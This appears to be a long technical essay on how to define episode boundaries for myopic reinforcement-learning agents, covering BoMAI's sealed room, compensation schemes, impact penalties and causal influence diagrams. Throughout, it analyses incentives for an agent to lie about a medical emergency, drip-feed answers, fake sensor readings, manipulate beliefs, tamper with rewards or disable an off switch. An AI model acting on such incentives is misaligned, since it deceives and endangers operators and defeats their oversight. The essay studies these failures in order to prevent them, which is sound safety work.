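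A related problem involves copies of the agent. After Cohen had explained why episode 117 cannot happen twice, a reader suggested that the agent might write something that leads people outside to run it again, in further copies of episode 117 that all end with high reward. The agent would care only about the run it is in, but it would not know which run that was. If the original run earns 14 and nine copies earn 30 each, an agent that considers itself equally likely to be any of the ten expects

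$$\frac{14 + 9 \times 30}{10} = 28.4$$

Cohen agreed that a world-model could represent this reasoning, and noted that it has the same form as the stored-reward hypothesis because both require the operator to leave the room first. It is easier to refute, though, because the data would rule it out as soon as two copies received different observations or rewards.

### An emergency that the agent denies

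In the cases so far, the agent could not change when the end signal arrived. In the sealed room, the formal episode keeps its full length because zeros fill the steps after an early exit, but the agent's words can affect when the zeros begin.

Wei Dai gave the clearest example of what could go wrong. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. The correct answer is yes, but the operator would then leave and the agent would get no reward for the rest of the episode, so the agent answers no.

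Suppose the episode has 100 steps, the agent earns 0.7 per step, and the operator would leave after step 10. The agent earns 7 if it tells the truth and 70 if it lies successfully. Even if the operator collapses at step 40 and enters nothing more, the lie still earns 28. The operator can't remove this incentive by rewarding honesty. No single reward can exceed 1, so a truthful answer can gain at most 1 over a lie at the step where the agent gives it, while the other 90 steps are worth 63.

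Cohen conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in writing that BoMAI would accomplish whatever task people wanted. An operator has to be able to turn the task into a reward without leaving the room. For a difficult question, "respond with an answer that sounds plausible to the operator" meets this requirement, but "respond with the true answer" does not. Cohen thought this restriction covered Dai's example.

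The restriction excludes more than emergencies. If a cancer researcher asks for a research proposal and the agent gives a complete one on step 10, the researcher goes back to the laboratory and the agent loses 90 steps of reward. The agent would get more reward by delivering the proposal in installments, each raising a question that only the next one answers. It has some reason to withhold any answer that is mainly useful outside the room.

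### One reward for the whole episode

As a remedy, Dai later proposed that the operator enter a single total reward at any time, or several totals with only the last one counting, instead of a reward at every step. This is possible because BoMAI can choose its policy for the whole episode at the start. The agent would then have no reason to keep the operator in the room just to collect more rewards. Cohen agreed that a single reward would work and added that entering it could end the episode.

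In the emergency, an operator could read the answer, enter 0.9 and leave at step 10, and the agent would get as much as if the conversation had lasted all 100 steps. Dai said this would partially address his example, and the agent still has some reasons to delay the operator. An operator who rushes to the hospital may forget to enter anything. More conversation might also raise the score. If only the last total counts, an agent that already has 0.8 has an incentive to keep the operator there as long as it might still reach 0.95. Cohen's version is safer in this respect because the first total is final.

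The drawback is slower feedback. If an operator gives one total score for 100 messages instead of scoring each one, the agent gets one piece of information about what the operator likes instead of 100.

### Paying the agent for missed steps

Designers could also keep the rewards for each step and compensate the agent for steps it misses. Let the episode have $m$ steps and suppose that the operator leaves after step $k$, when the agent has earned $R_k$. Staying would earn an average of $v$ for each remaining step. If the software pays a fixed amount $c$ for each missed step instead of zero, the totals are

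$$\text{leaving: } R_k + (m-k)\,c \qquad\qquad \text{staying: } R_k + (m-k)\,v$$

The difference is $(m-k)(c-v)$. The agent prefers the operator to leave if $c$ is greater than $v$ and to stay if $c$ is less than $v$, and it has no preference if they are equal. The time remaining affects the strength of the preference but not its direction. In the emergency example, staying always earns 70, and leaving after step 10 earns the following amounts.

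| Payment per missed step | Total if the operator leaves | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Staying |
| 0.5 | 52 | Staying |
| 0.7 | 70 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 88 | Leaving |
| 1 | 97 | Leaving |

With a reward of 0.9, the agent no longer denies real emergencies, but it has an incentive to report false ones. It does better if the operator leaves after the first message.

No fixed compensation can avoid both problems, because $v$ varies. If the compensation is 0.7, the agent will try to keep a generous operator who gives 0.9 per step and to get rid of a strict one who gives 0.4. It may also know better than the designers which kind of operator it has. The designers could give the agent exactly the reward it expected from staying, but they would have to extract that expectation from the agent's world-model, which they may not be able to interpret.

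Even perfect compensation would only make the agent indifferent. Cohen and colleagues specify that BoMAI breaks ties between equally good policies arbitrarily, so an indifferent agent might or might not tell the truth about an emergency. Any small extra reward for a good answer would then be enough to make the agent give one, whereas without compensation that reward would have to outweigh 63 points.

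### How the sign of the rewards changes the agent's attitude

Compensation turns out to be equivalent to shifting the scale of the rewards. If the agent earns $v$ at every step, then leaving after step $k$ gives $kv + (m-k)c$ and staying gives $mv$. Subtracting the constant $mc$ from both leaves their order unchanged and gives

$$\text{leaving: } k\,(v-c) \qquad\qquad \text{staying: } m\,(v-c)$$

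Giving the agent a reward of $c$ for each missed step therefore has the same effect as subtracting $c$ from every reward and giving no reward after the end. The subtraction matters when the agent can influence the episode's length, but not when the length is fixed, because it then changes every total by the same amount.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for AIXI-style agents. It defines death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions. For an agent that maximizes reward, this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. An agent that knows its true environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will avoid any action that leads to certain death if another action has positive value. If the rewards are all negative, it will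 choose certain death whenever it can.

In the emergency example, subtracting 1 from every reward turns 0.7 into −0.3. The total reward is then −3 for leaving after step 10 and −30 for staying. An agent in the sealed room with rewards on this scale would try to get the operator to the button as fast as possible, perhaps by making a frightening claim that the operator then takes home.

Martin and colleagues see this as a possible safety measure, because an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself further. Designers would not need to specify what should trigger this. The paper acknowledges that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its own operation would be very difficult. Designers face the same difficulty with an agent that has an incentive to end its episode, because they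 have to make the easiest way to end it harmless.

### Learning from an end that leaves no data

An agent can learn about an end signal only if its data continue afterwards. BoMAI's history covers all earlier episodes, so it contains many ends. An agent whose data simply stop cannot learn from that event, and Martin and colleagues show that this biases its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that each step carries a 10 percent risk of death or none at all. After surviving 20 steps, it assigns the risky hypothesis a probability of

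$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{0.9^{20} + 1} \approx 0.11$$

The agent becomes more confident that it is safe, regardless of the true risk, because no experience could be evidence against its safety. In the limit, AIXI becomes certain that it will survive on the course it is taking, though it may still believe that another action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

The agent also has to assign a value to a history that stops. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some of them stop producing predictions, so their probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. They think it is just as natural to interpret the shortfall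 as ignorance, where anything could happen after the program stops. Under this interpretation, one cautious rule is to value a stopped history by its worst possible continuation.

Their example of a "perilous" environment can show how much this matters. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the interaction stops before the payment arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if nothing follows the end, so an agent that expects death chooses action 1. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so under the cautious rule every missed step counts as 1. The agent is still running at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and always choosing action 2 is worth

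$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1 + 2^{-t}) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

The agent now prefers action 2. The cautious rule has the same effect here as a reward of 1 for each missed step, although nobody chose to give that reward. If 0 is among the possible rewards and none are negative, as in BoMAI, the worst continuation gives no reward and both interpretations lead to the same choice. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

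### A fixed number of steps

The most direct way to stop the agent from moving the end of an episode is to fix the episode's length. If every episode lasts 100 steps and the door stays locked until the end, the agent loses nothing by answering truthfully about an emergency, because the operator stays either way. But the patient then spends another 90 steps in a locked room. For safety, people need a button that lets them leave early, and this brings back the choice between zeros, compensation and a single total.

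The approach of a fixed end also changes how much risk is worth taking. Pardo and colleagues simulated a car that is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. On each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one place half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward one place 80 percent of the time but causes a crash 10 percent of the time. If the car is one place from the exit with two steps left, staying in the queue first and overtaking only if that fails gives it a 90 percent chance of success, compared with 88 percent for overtaking at once. With one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for staying. An agent that can observe the time left learns to adapt in this way, because a crash on the last step loses only the reward it might have earned on that step.

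An agent without a clock may wrongly conclude that it can control when a fixed-length episode ends. If it stands in one place for a whole episode of $T$ steps, it will estimate from its data that the episode ends from that place with probability $1/T$ per step. If it always moves away at once, it will estimate a probability of zero. Pardo and colleagues describe this as a source of poor and unstable policies. The agent could put effort into avoiding an end it cannot delay.

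Designers also have to choose the unit for an episode's limit. Pardo and colleagues note that robots can use clock time instead of a number of steps. In a conversation with a reward for each message, a one-hour limit gives the agent an incentive to keep messages short. At 0.7 per message, an agent whose exchanges take 30 seconds earns 84 in the hour, and one whose exchanges take three minutes earns 14. An agent that could slow the clock would also get more rewards before the episode ended. A limit of 100 messages removes the incentive to keep messages short, but the operator may then be in the room for one hour or for five.

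A fixed step count ignores the state of the kitchen, so the episode ends at the 600th step even if the tap is running. If designers want the episode to last until the tap is closed and the sink is empty, they can write an $E$ that checks for this in the camera images. The robot can then end the episode by closing the tap and emptying the sink, or by turning the camera toward a picture of an empty sink. If rewards are positive, the robot has an incentive to postpone the end, which it can do by leaving one cup in view.

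## Boundaries defined over states of the world

When the dishwashing robot ends its episode by pointing the camera at a picture of an empty sink, the image has changed but the dishes are still dirty. Designers can rule this out by defining the end over the world itself. They choose a set $B$ of world states, such as every state in which the sink is empty or every state in which a certain door is open. If $s_t$ is the true state of the world at step $t$, the episode ends at the first step for which

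$$s_t \in B$$

The picture does not put the world into $B$, so the episode continues.

The terminal states of ordinary reinforcement learning are also states of the world. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent typically resets its internal state and its surroundings after reaching one. An open door resets neither, and the operator walks through it, closes it and comes back the next morning. A physical boundary therefore has to end the episode without resetting the world.

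### Setting the discount factor to zero

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a way to write this down. The discount factor is usually one fixed number. White lets it depend on the transition, meaning the current state, the action and the next state. With $\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1} R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2} R_{t+3} + \dots$$

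A discount factor of zero on one transition removes every later reward, because every later term in the return is multiplied by that factor. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 on each of five steps, and the discount factor is 0 on the third transition, when the door opens, and 1 on the others. The return is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 = 2.1. The third reward still counts because it arrives with the transition, not after it. This requires neither a reset nor an added terminal state.

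The discount factor of zero has to belong to a transition, not a state. The door of the sealed room is open while the operator is coming in, so a rule that ended the episode whenever the door was open would trigger before the episode began. Only the change from closed to open should end the episode. White illustrates the problem with a row of three positions, where each step gives a reward of -1 and the task ends when the agent steps right from the third position, which takes it back to the first. If designers attach the zero to arriving at the first position, stepping left from the second position also ends the task. The agent then values that step as highly as stepping right from the third.

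In a larger example, a simulated taxi loses 1 point per step of driving and a little more for each turn, and the penalty for turning doubles with a passenger aboard. With a factor of zero on the pick-up, the taxi minimized its turns on the way to the passenger, ignored which way it would be facing on arrival, and earned −8 for the whole trip. With a factor of 0.1, it arrived facing a better direction and earned −7.7. When White attached the factor of zero to the state of being at the platform with a passenger aboard, the taxi kept leaving the platform and coming back without ever delivering anyone, because each return cut off the penalties for the rest of the journey.

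White recommends the softer factor of 0.1 where later events matter a little. A designer who relies on myopia cannot use this factor because, like ordinary discounting, it leaves some weight on rewards after the boundary. The designer has to use the harder cut-off and accept its drawbacks, such as the extra turns.

### Detecting and describing the true state

The discount function takes the true state as input, but the computer has only sensor readings, so designers still need a detector, which is a function of the data like any end signal. Defining the boundary over states makes it possible for the detector to be wrong. If the picture of the empty sink triggers the detector, engineers can treat that as an error and correct it, perhaps by putting a scale under the dish rack, whereas under a definition over observations the picture really does end the episode.

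Extra sensors help less against a capable agent than against random failures. If two sensors each miss an open door once in 1,000 times and fail independently, both miss it once in a million times. But an agent that gains from the error will look for plans that make both sensors fail together.

Cohen and colleagues' sealed room avoids most of this difficulty because the software completes the record before the door unlocks, so it does not have to detect the door opening. This works only for states that the designers' own equipment brings about, and that equipment cannot guarantee an empty sink.

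The designers also have to describe the state they mean. Cohen and colleagues define a "real-world feature" as a partial function from the state of the real world to a number between 0 and 1. For example, "the door is open" could have the value 1 when it is, 0 when the door is closed, and no value in a world without the door. A feature is "properly timed" if it has a value at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever the agent does. The reward entered since the last action is one such feature. Cohen and colleagues don't define the state of the real world, which they consider a metaphysical question outside the paper's scope. They say a mathematically precise construction would be an enormous project, but their theorem requires only that it be possible in principle. An engineer has to write down an actual set of states.

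Demski and Garrabrant list two open problems that make such boundaries harder to define. One is multi-level modeling, or how an agent should combine descriptions of the same world at different levels. For example, a door appears in a description of a room's furniture but not in a description of its atoms. The other is the "ontological crisis", in which an agent discovers that its goal uses concepts that do not match the world. Suppose designers care about whether information can leave the room, and they specify the boundary by the angle of the door's hinge. If someone discovers a signal that passes through the closed door, an angle of zero no longer means that information cannot leave.

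### Where the named state and the agent's influence come apart

Suppose a robot works in an ordinary office, and its episode ends when the door is open at least 5 degrees. The table shows how this boundary applies in four situations.

| Situation | Has the named state occurred? | Has the robot's influence stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| The door is ajar by 2 degrees | No | No, sound and light pass through the gap |
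| The robot posted a letter at noon, and the door opened at one | Yes | No, the letter is still on its way |
| The robot set a timer to place an order tomorrow, and the door opened | Yes | No, the main effect has not begun |
| The door opened, and a colleague left with a changed belief | Yes | No, the colleague will act on the belief |

Under the current threshold for the door, the robot can call to someone in the corridor and benefit from the result before the episode ends. A stricter threshold would prevent this. The letter could also help the robot before one o'clock if a courier delivered it quickly and the recipient telephoned the office. After one o'clock the letter still has effects, but they don't add to the robot's reward for that episode.

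The timer is hard to find by inspecting the room, because when the door opens it may have changed only a few electrical charges in a memory chip. The belief is harder still to find, because nobody can list the brain states that amount to holding it. Changing beliefs is also the reason for running BoMAI.

Designers could add conditions to $B$, such as no letters in the post and no timers running, but these conditions would cover only the effects the designers had thought of. Nor can the episode continue until all of the agent's influence has stopped, because it would never end. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out that every action or inaction changes the future subtly but irreversibly. A more general approach is to require the final state to be close to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

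### What would have happened anyway

*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, divides this requirement into three problems: choosing a default world for comparison, measuring the difference from it, and predicting what an action will do. Designers usually turn the difference into a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent, at each step,

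$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is the default or "baseline" state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent is penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state, so it takes the dish off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it. A kitchen robot with the same penalty might try to stop its owner from eating.

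An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both versions. But the agent may gain by undoing its own work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for every further step the vase stays intact, and it puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. With this penalty, the dishwashing robot might dirty the plates again after earning its points for washing them.

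To prevent offsetting, designers can compare the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on just the latest step. The agent is then penalized once for each change and has no reason to reverse it. However, this stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it later breaks, it breaks in the baseline too, because it was already on the belt, so the comparison shows no difference.

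The remedy is to simulate two futures, one from the current state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both. The penalty compares them at every later step $k$ with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. This could detect the timer in the office, but a permanent change that begins $N$ steps later has a total weight of $\gamma^N$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step per second, a change that begins in a minute has 55 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and a change that begins tomorrow has practically none. For tomorrow's change to have half the weight, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.999992. By choosing $\gamma$, designers therefore set a separate time limit for side effects, which has to be much later than the limit for rewards.

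This conflicts with myopia because, if the penalty depends on how the world turns out tomorrow, the agent has a reason to control tomorrow, for example by keeping people from acting on its letter. Designers can avoid this by using a forecast to calculate the penalty before the episode ends, but then the agent can gain by corrupting the forecast. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related concern about their proposal, in which the AI calculates its penalty with its own probability estimates. The AI might modify the part that produces those estimates.

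Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

### A test in small grid worlds

The measure of deviation matters as much as the baseline. A measure based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states. Three vases, each whole or broken, have eight possible states. If nobody can mend a vase, breaking one puts four of the eight out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875.

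The experiments tested the penalties on simple learning agents and averaged the results over 20 runs. Besides the sushi and vase tasks, the agents had to push a box out of the way without getting it stuck in a corner. A score of 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means the undesired behavior. The table gives results for the discounted version of relative reachability, which also penalizes changes that take time to reverse.

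| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Compared with the starting state | 0 | high | high |
| Compared with inaction from the start | high | 0 | high |
| Compared with inaction on the latest step | high | high | high |

Only the stepwise baseline did well on all three tasks. The agent without a penalty scored higher on the sushi and vase tasks than agents with a badly chosen penalty, so a poor penalty can create a new problem.

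In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. Penalties that counted only lost opportunities, measured against a baseline of inaction from the start, did not prevent this. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so disabling the switch only adds to what it can reach. Penalties that counted gains as well as losses did prevent it, though they can also discourage useful changes.

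These agents had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing, and the method calculates reachability between every pair of states. Forty kitchen objects that can each be in ten places have $10^{40}$ arrangements, so no computer could do this calculation for a real kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, but they do not claim a complete solution.

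### Why the comparison has to be coarse

Even with a perfect simulator, it would not be useful to compare the exact states of the world with and without the robot. A robot that raises its arm disturbs the air, and small disturbances grow in a chaotic system such as the weather. If a difference of one part in a trillion doubled every day, it would be as large as the quantity itself after 40 days. At the level of atoms, a careful robot and a reckless one would both leave the world completely different from how it would have been without them.

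Armstrong and Levinstein respond by comparing only broad features. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it does not. They describe each possible world by a list $V$ of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values $v$:

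$$R = \max_v \left|P(V=v \mid X) - P(V=v \mid \neg X)\right|$$

They think the list would need millions or even billions of features, so that a powerful AI could not take control of much without disturbing some of them.

Because the formula compares probabilities, it ignores effects that nobody could foresee. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but many other minor events could have done the same, so Armstrong and Levinstein do not count it as high impact. *Low impact agency* also limits the comparison to predictable effects, because chaos can change broad features of the world too. A letter written to swing the election would count if the AI could predict that it would work.

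The penalty works less well for useful advice, which changes the world predictably. Even the news that the AI had done something might affect economic policy or the development of other AI systems. Designers could start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing and then reduce it gradually. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million reductions might make no difference and the next might skip the safe range and make the penalty dangerously light.

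They therefore suggest exempting the AI's message $O$ from the penalty. The comparison is then between $P(V \mid X, O)$ and $P(V \mid \neg X, O)$. In the second case, a random device happened to produce the same message. The AI is then penalized for every effect except those of the message's content, which they acknowledge can still be very dangerous. BoMAI's walls are already meant to block everything except what the operator remembers, so this penalty would add little to the sealed room. It would be more useful for the office robot, since it would apply to the timer.

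### Where the agent stops and the world starts

Defining a boundary over world states also requires deciding what belongs to the world. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that this decision affects what stays the same from one episode to the next. The paper defines the "core" of a task as the longest sequences of steps that every successful episode contains in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. If an agent has to get through a locked door, every successful episode includes finding the key, reaching the door and opening it. In an unchanging world with one agent, the core depends on the task and not on the agent's current behavior.

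If a second agent is learning in the same place and the first treats it as part of the world, the world as the first agent experiences it changes as the second learns. Say the door opens only when the first agent pushes and the second pulls. If the second pulls 20 percent of the time, the first agent's pushes open the door 20 percent of the time. Once the second has learned to pull 90 percent of the time, pushing works 90 percent of the time, even though the door is the same.

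The core can also change. If the second agent learns to get the key without help, any step in which the first agent had to help disappears from the core. Malenfant proves that two successive episodes may share only their final state. How long a shared step lasts depends on how fast the other agent learns. In a simulated corridor, the step lasted for about twice as many episodes when the partner learned half as fast.

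The operator also learns, so "the door is open" can refer to the same hinge position in episodes 1 and 500 even though what leads the operator to open the door has changed completely. Malenfant notes that the game as a whole stays fixed if one counts both learners together. For the sealed room, that would mean treating the computer and the operator as a single agent, part of which would leave the room at the end of every episode.

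## Boundaries defined over causal paths

The letter in the post and the timer in the memory chip still have effects after the office door opens, but they can no longer raise the robot's reward for the episode. Whether the robot has a reason to send the letter depends on whether the letter can affect a reward that counts. Designers can define the boundary on that basis alone, by tracing every route through which an action could affect a reward in the same episode. Anything on none of these routes lies outside the episode, even if it happens in the same room at the same moment.

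### Drawing what an agent has reason to control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws causal paths in a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node represents the agent's choice, utility nodes represent the rewards it maximizes, and structure nodes represent everything else in the model. An arrow means one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before choosing.

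In one example, a system maximizes clicks by picking which posts a user sees. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to polarize the user to make clicks more predictable.

Suppose that political posts get 70 clicks and apolitical posts get 60. Now imagine that the user sees the political posts but keeps the opinions they would have had after the apolitical ones, and clicks only 50 times. The change in opinions was worth 20 clicks, so the system has a control incentive over the user's opinions. In general, an agent has a control incentive over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some alternative action $a$ gives

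$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_a}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[U\right]$$

Here $U$ is the agent's total reward, and $U_{X_a}$ is the total if $X$ took the value it would have had after action $a$ while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. Both expectations are conditional on what the agent has observed.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers that fits the diagram. The incentive may be absent in a particular case, for example if opinions have no effect on clicks. But if there is no path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, so designers can rule it out without measuring anything, provided that they have drawn the arrows correctly.

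The test also suggests a repair, in which designers build a model of the user's original opinions, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks the model predicts. The posts still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer lead to a utility node.

### The sealed room as a diagram

A diagram of the sealed room needs six nodes. The decision is the agent's plan for the text it will show during the episode. The other nodes are the operator's state of mind while the door is closed, the time at which the door opens, the rewards of this episode, the outside world after the door opens, and the rewards of later episodes. The arrows run as follows:

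- The text affects the operator's mind.
- The operator's mind affects this episode's rewards, the time at which the door opens, and the outside world.
- The time at which the door opens affects this episode's rewards, because the software fills in zeros after an early exit, and it affects the outside world.
- The outside world affects the rewards of later episodes.

Only two paths lead from the text to this episode's rewards, one through the operator's mind and the other through the operator's mind and then the door. The agent can therefore have control incentives over the operator's mind and the door, which is why it might flatter the operator or deny a medical emergency. The text also affects the outside world, but the only arrow out of that node leads to later rewards, which are not utility nodes for a myopic agent, so the agent cannot have a control incentive over the outside world, whatever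 numbers are assigned to the diagram.

Each premise of the safety argument keeps something out of this diagram. The later rewards are structure nodes because of myopia. No arrow runs from the operator's mind to the outside world before the door opens, because of containment, and none runs from the outside world back to this episode's rewards, because of timing. The outside world does affect those rewards through the operator, who may arrive in a bad mood after a difficult journey, but the text comes too late to affect that journey.

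A leak in the wall would add a seventh node, the outside world during the episode, with an arrow from the operator and perhaps another back into the room. The stored-reward problem also adds an arrow. If the reward that counts is the number someone later reads from memory, a path runs from the text through the operator and the outside world to the memory cell.

### An episode as everything between action and reward

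A comment on Carlsmith's essay about episodes turns the path test into a definition. The commenter starts from the mediators, meaning every $X$ that lies on a path from some action to some reward. These are spread over time and space, and the commenter suggests that an episode is roughly their convex hull, which is the smallest region that contains them all and the straight line between any two of its points. This proposal adds spatial limits to Carlsmith's incentivized episode, which is only a period of time.

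The hull can contain many things the agent has no reason to control, so for safety the set of mediators is more informative than the hull. The dishwashing robot's mediators include the plates, the owner's journey home, the owner's judgment and the scoring app. If the owner scores only the plates, the flood is not a mediator, but it happens in the same kitchen during the same two hours, so it falls inside the hull. If the person scoring the robot were on the other side of the planet, the hull would run through the Earth's core.

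The definition also takes the rewards as given, so designers still have to decide which rewards belong together. If they include every reward the agent ever receives, nearly everything it can affect is a mediator and the episode is the agent's whole life.

Even so, the definition handles some hard cases better than an end signal does. When the agent maximizes the stored reward, the end signal arrives on time and does not indicate a problem. Under the mediator definition, the episode lasts until someone reads the memory cell for the last time, and it includes anyone who might be persuaded to alter the cell before then. If the reward is instead the number the operator enters, the cell is not a mediator and the episode ends in the room. The definition gives a sensible boundary in both cases, but designers cannot use it to determine which of the two numbers their agent is maximizing.

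The diagram has to represent the operator's beliefs at more than one time, because the episode boundary can fall between them. A belief the operator holds at three o'clock, with the door closed, is a mediator for that episode, but the same belief at five o'clock, on the train home, is not. The boundary correctly implies that the agent has a reason to control the earlier belief and no reason to control the later one. However, the later belief follows from the earlier one, so an agent that manipulates the operator in the room also affects what the operator does at home.

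Suppose an agent forecasts a company's profit, people read the forecast, and software rewards the agent for accuracy when the company publishes its accounts twelve months later. Engineers may log this as a one-step episode, but the mediators between the forecast and the reward include the readers and the company's managers, customers and accountants over the whole year. An agent that cares only about this episode's reward has a reason to influence all of them, so myopia offers almost no protection. Locking the door while the agent writes its forecast would not help either.

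The value of useful work, such as a research proposal or a medical treatment, often takes months to appear. Several designs therefore try to remove the unwanted causal paths without using physical barriers.

### Giving no credit for part of an effect

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) leaves the physical paths in place and changes what the agent maximizes. The designers first choose variables to protect, called "delicate state", which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs may qualify because no one should tell a machine which beliefs are better. The market price of an asset may qualify because manipulating it is illegal. The reward function's program may qualify because, once altered, it might no longer penalize the alteration.

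The agent then maximizes only the effect of its action on reward that does not pass through the protected variables. To calculate this, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out the value $Z_{\bar a}$ that the protected variables would have had if the agent had taken it. They then score each possible action $a$ by

$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

which is the reward from doing $a$ in a world where the protected variables behave as if the agent had done $\bar a$.

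Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 0.7 by doing honest work. If it tampers instead, it earns 0.2 from the task and 0.8 through changes in the outside world. The designers protect the outside world and choose idleness as the default, under which the outside world adds nothing to the reward.

| Action | Reward from the task | Reward through the outside world | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
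|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tampering | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

An ordinary agent tampers, while an agent with the path-specific objective does the task as intended, because tampering brings it no reward along the protected path. The objective includes no penalty, unlike proposals that penalize an agent for its impact on the world.

The same method could help with stored rewards. One existing proposal, which Farquhar and colleagues count as a special case of theirs, scores future states with a frozen copy of the reward function, so the agent gains nothing by altering the function. But the training software then has to calculate the reward from a model of what would have happened, instead of reading it from the record.

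### Ice cream and news articles

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in two small simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can barge that person into the river. The person's position is the protected variable.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. If the designers had thought to include a penalty of 11 for barging, the same behavior would score −1. The agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way and scores 1 with or without the penalty.

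The researchers then made the agent act at random 10 percent of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When this happened, it took the short way because the path was now clear. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging included. The agent doesn't change the protected variable to increase its reward, but it does use changes that have already happened. An office robot of this kind would not prop the door open to get help from the corridor, but it would accept help if a colleague had left the door open. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what people want.

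The second simulation was the article recommender that Krueger and colleagues used to test context swapping. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. Farquhar and colleagues protected the users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty by recommending well. They tried three ways of estimating how interests would have developed without the agent's influence. One kept the interests at their starting values, another assumed that each user's favorite topic grew slightly more popular at every step, and the third simulated a system that recommended articles at random.

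All three reduced the drift in users' interests over 2,000 steps without meaningfully harming accuracy or noticeably affecting loyalty, and each added less than 15 percent to the training time. The simulated random recommender worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the system more accurate and caused more drift.

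The drift never disappeared. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even completely random recommendations changed them.

### Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer

A question-answering system shows the problem of the one-year forecast in its simplest form, because people read its answers and act on them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes this as a basic difficulty with the idea of an oracle, whose advice can change the outcome it is about.

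Automatic scoring is the simplest way to remove the reader from the causal path between an answer and its reward. If a machine checks each answer and fixes the reward before anyone reads the answer, the reader's reaction can't affect the reward. This works for a mathematical proof that software can check, but a machine can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, and people will want to read the forecast before then.

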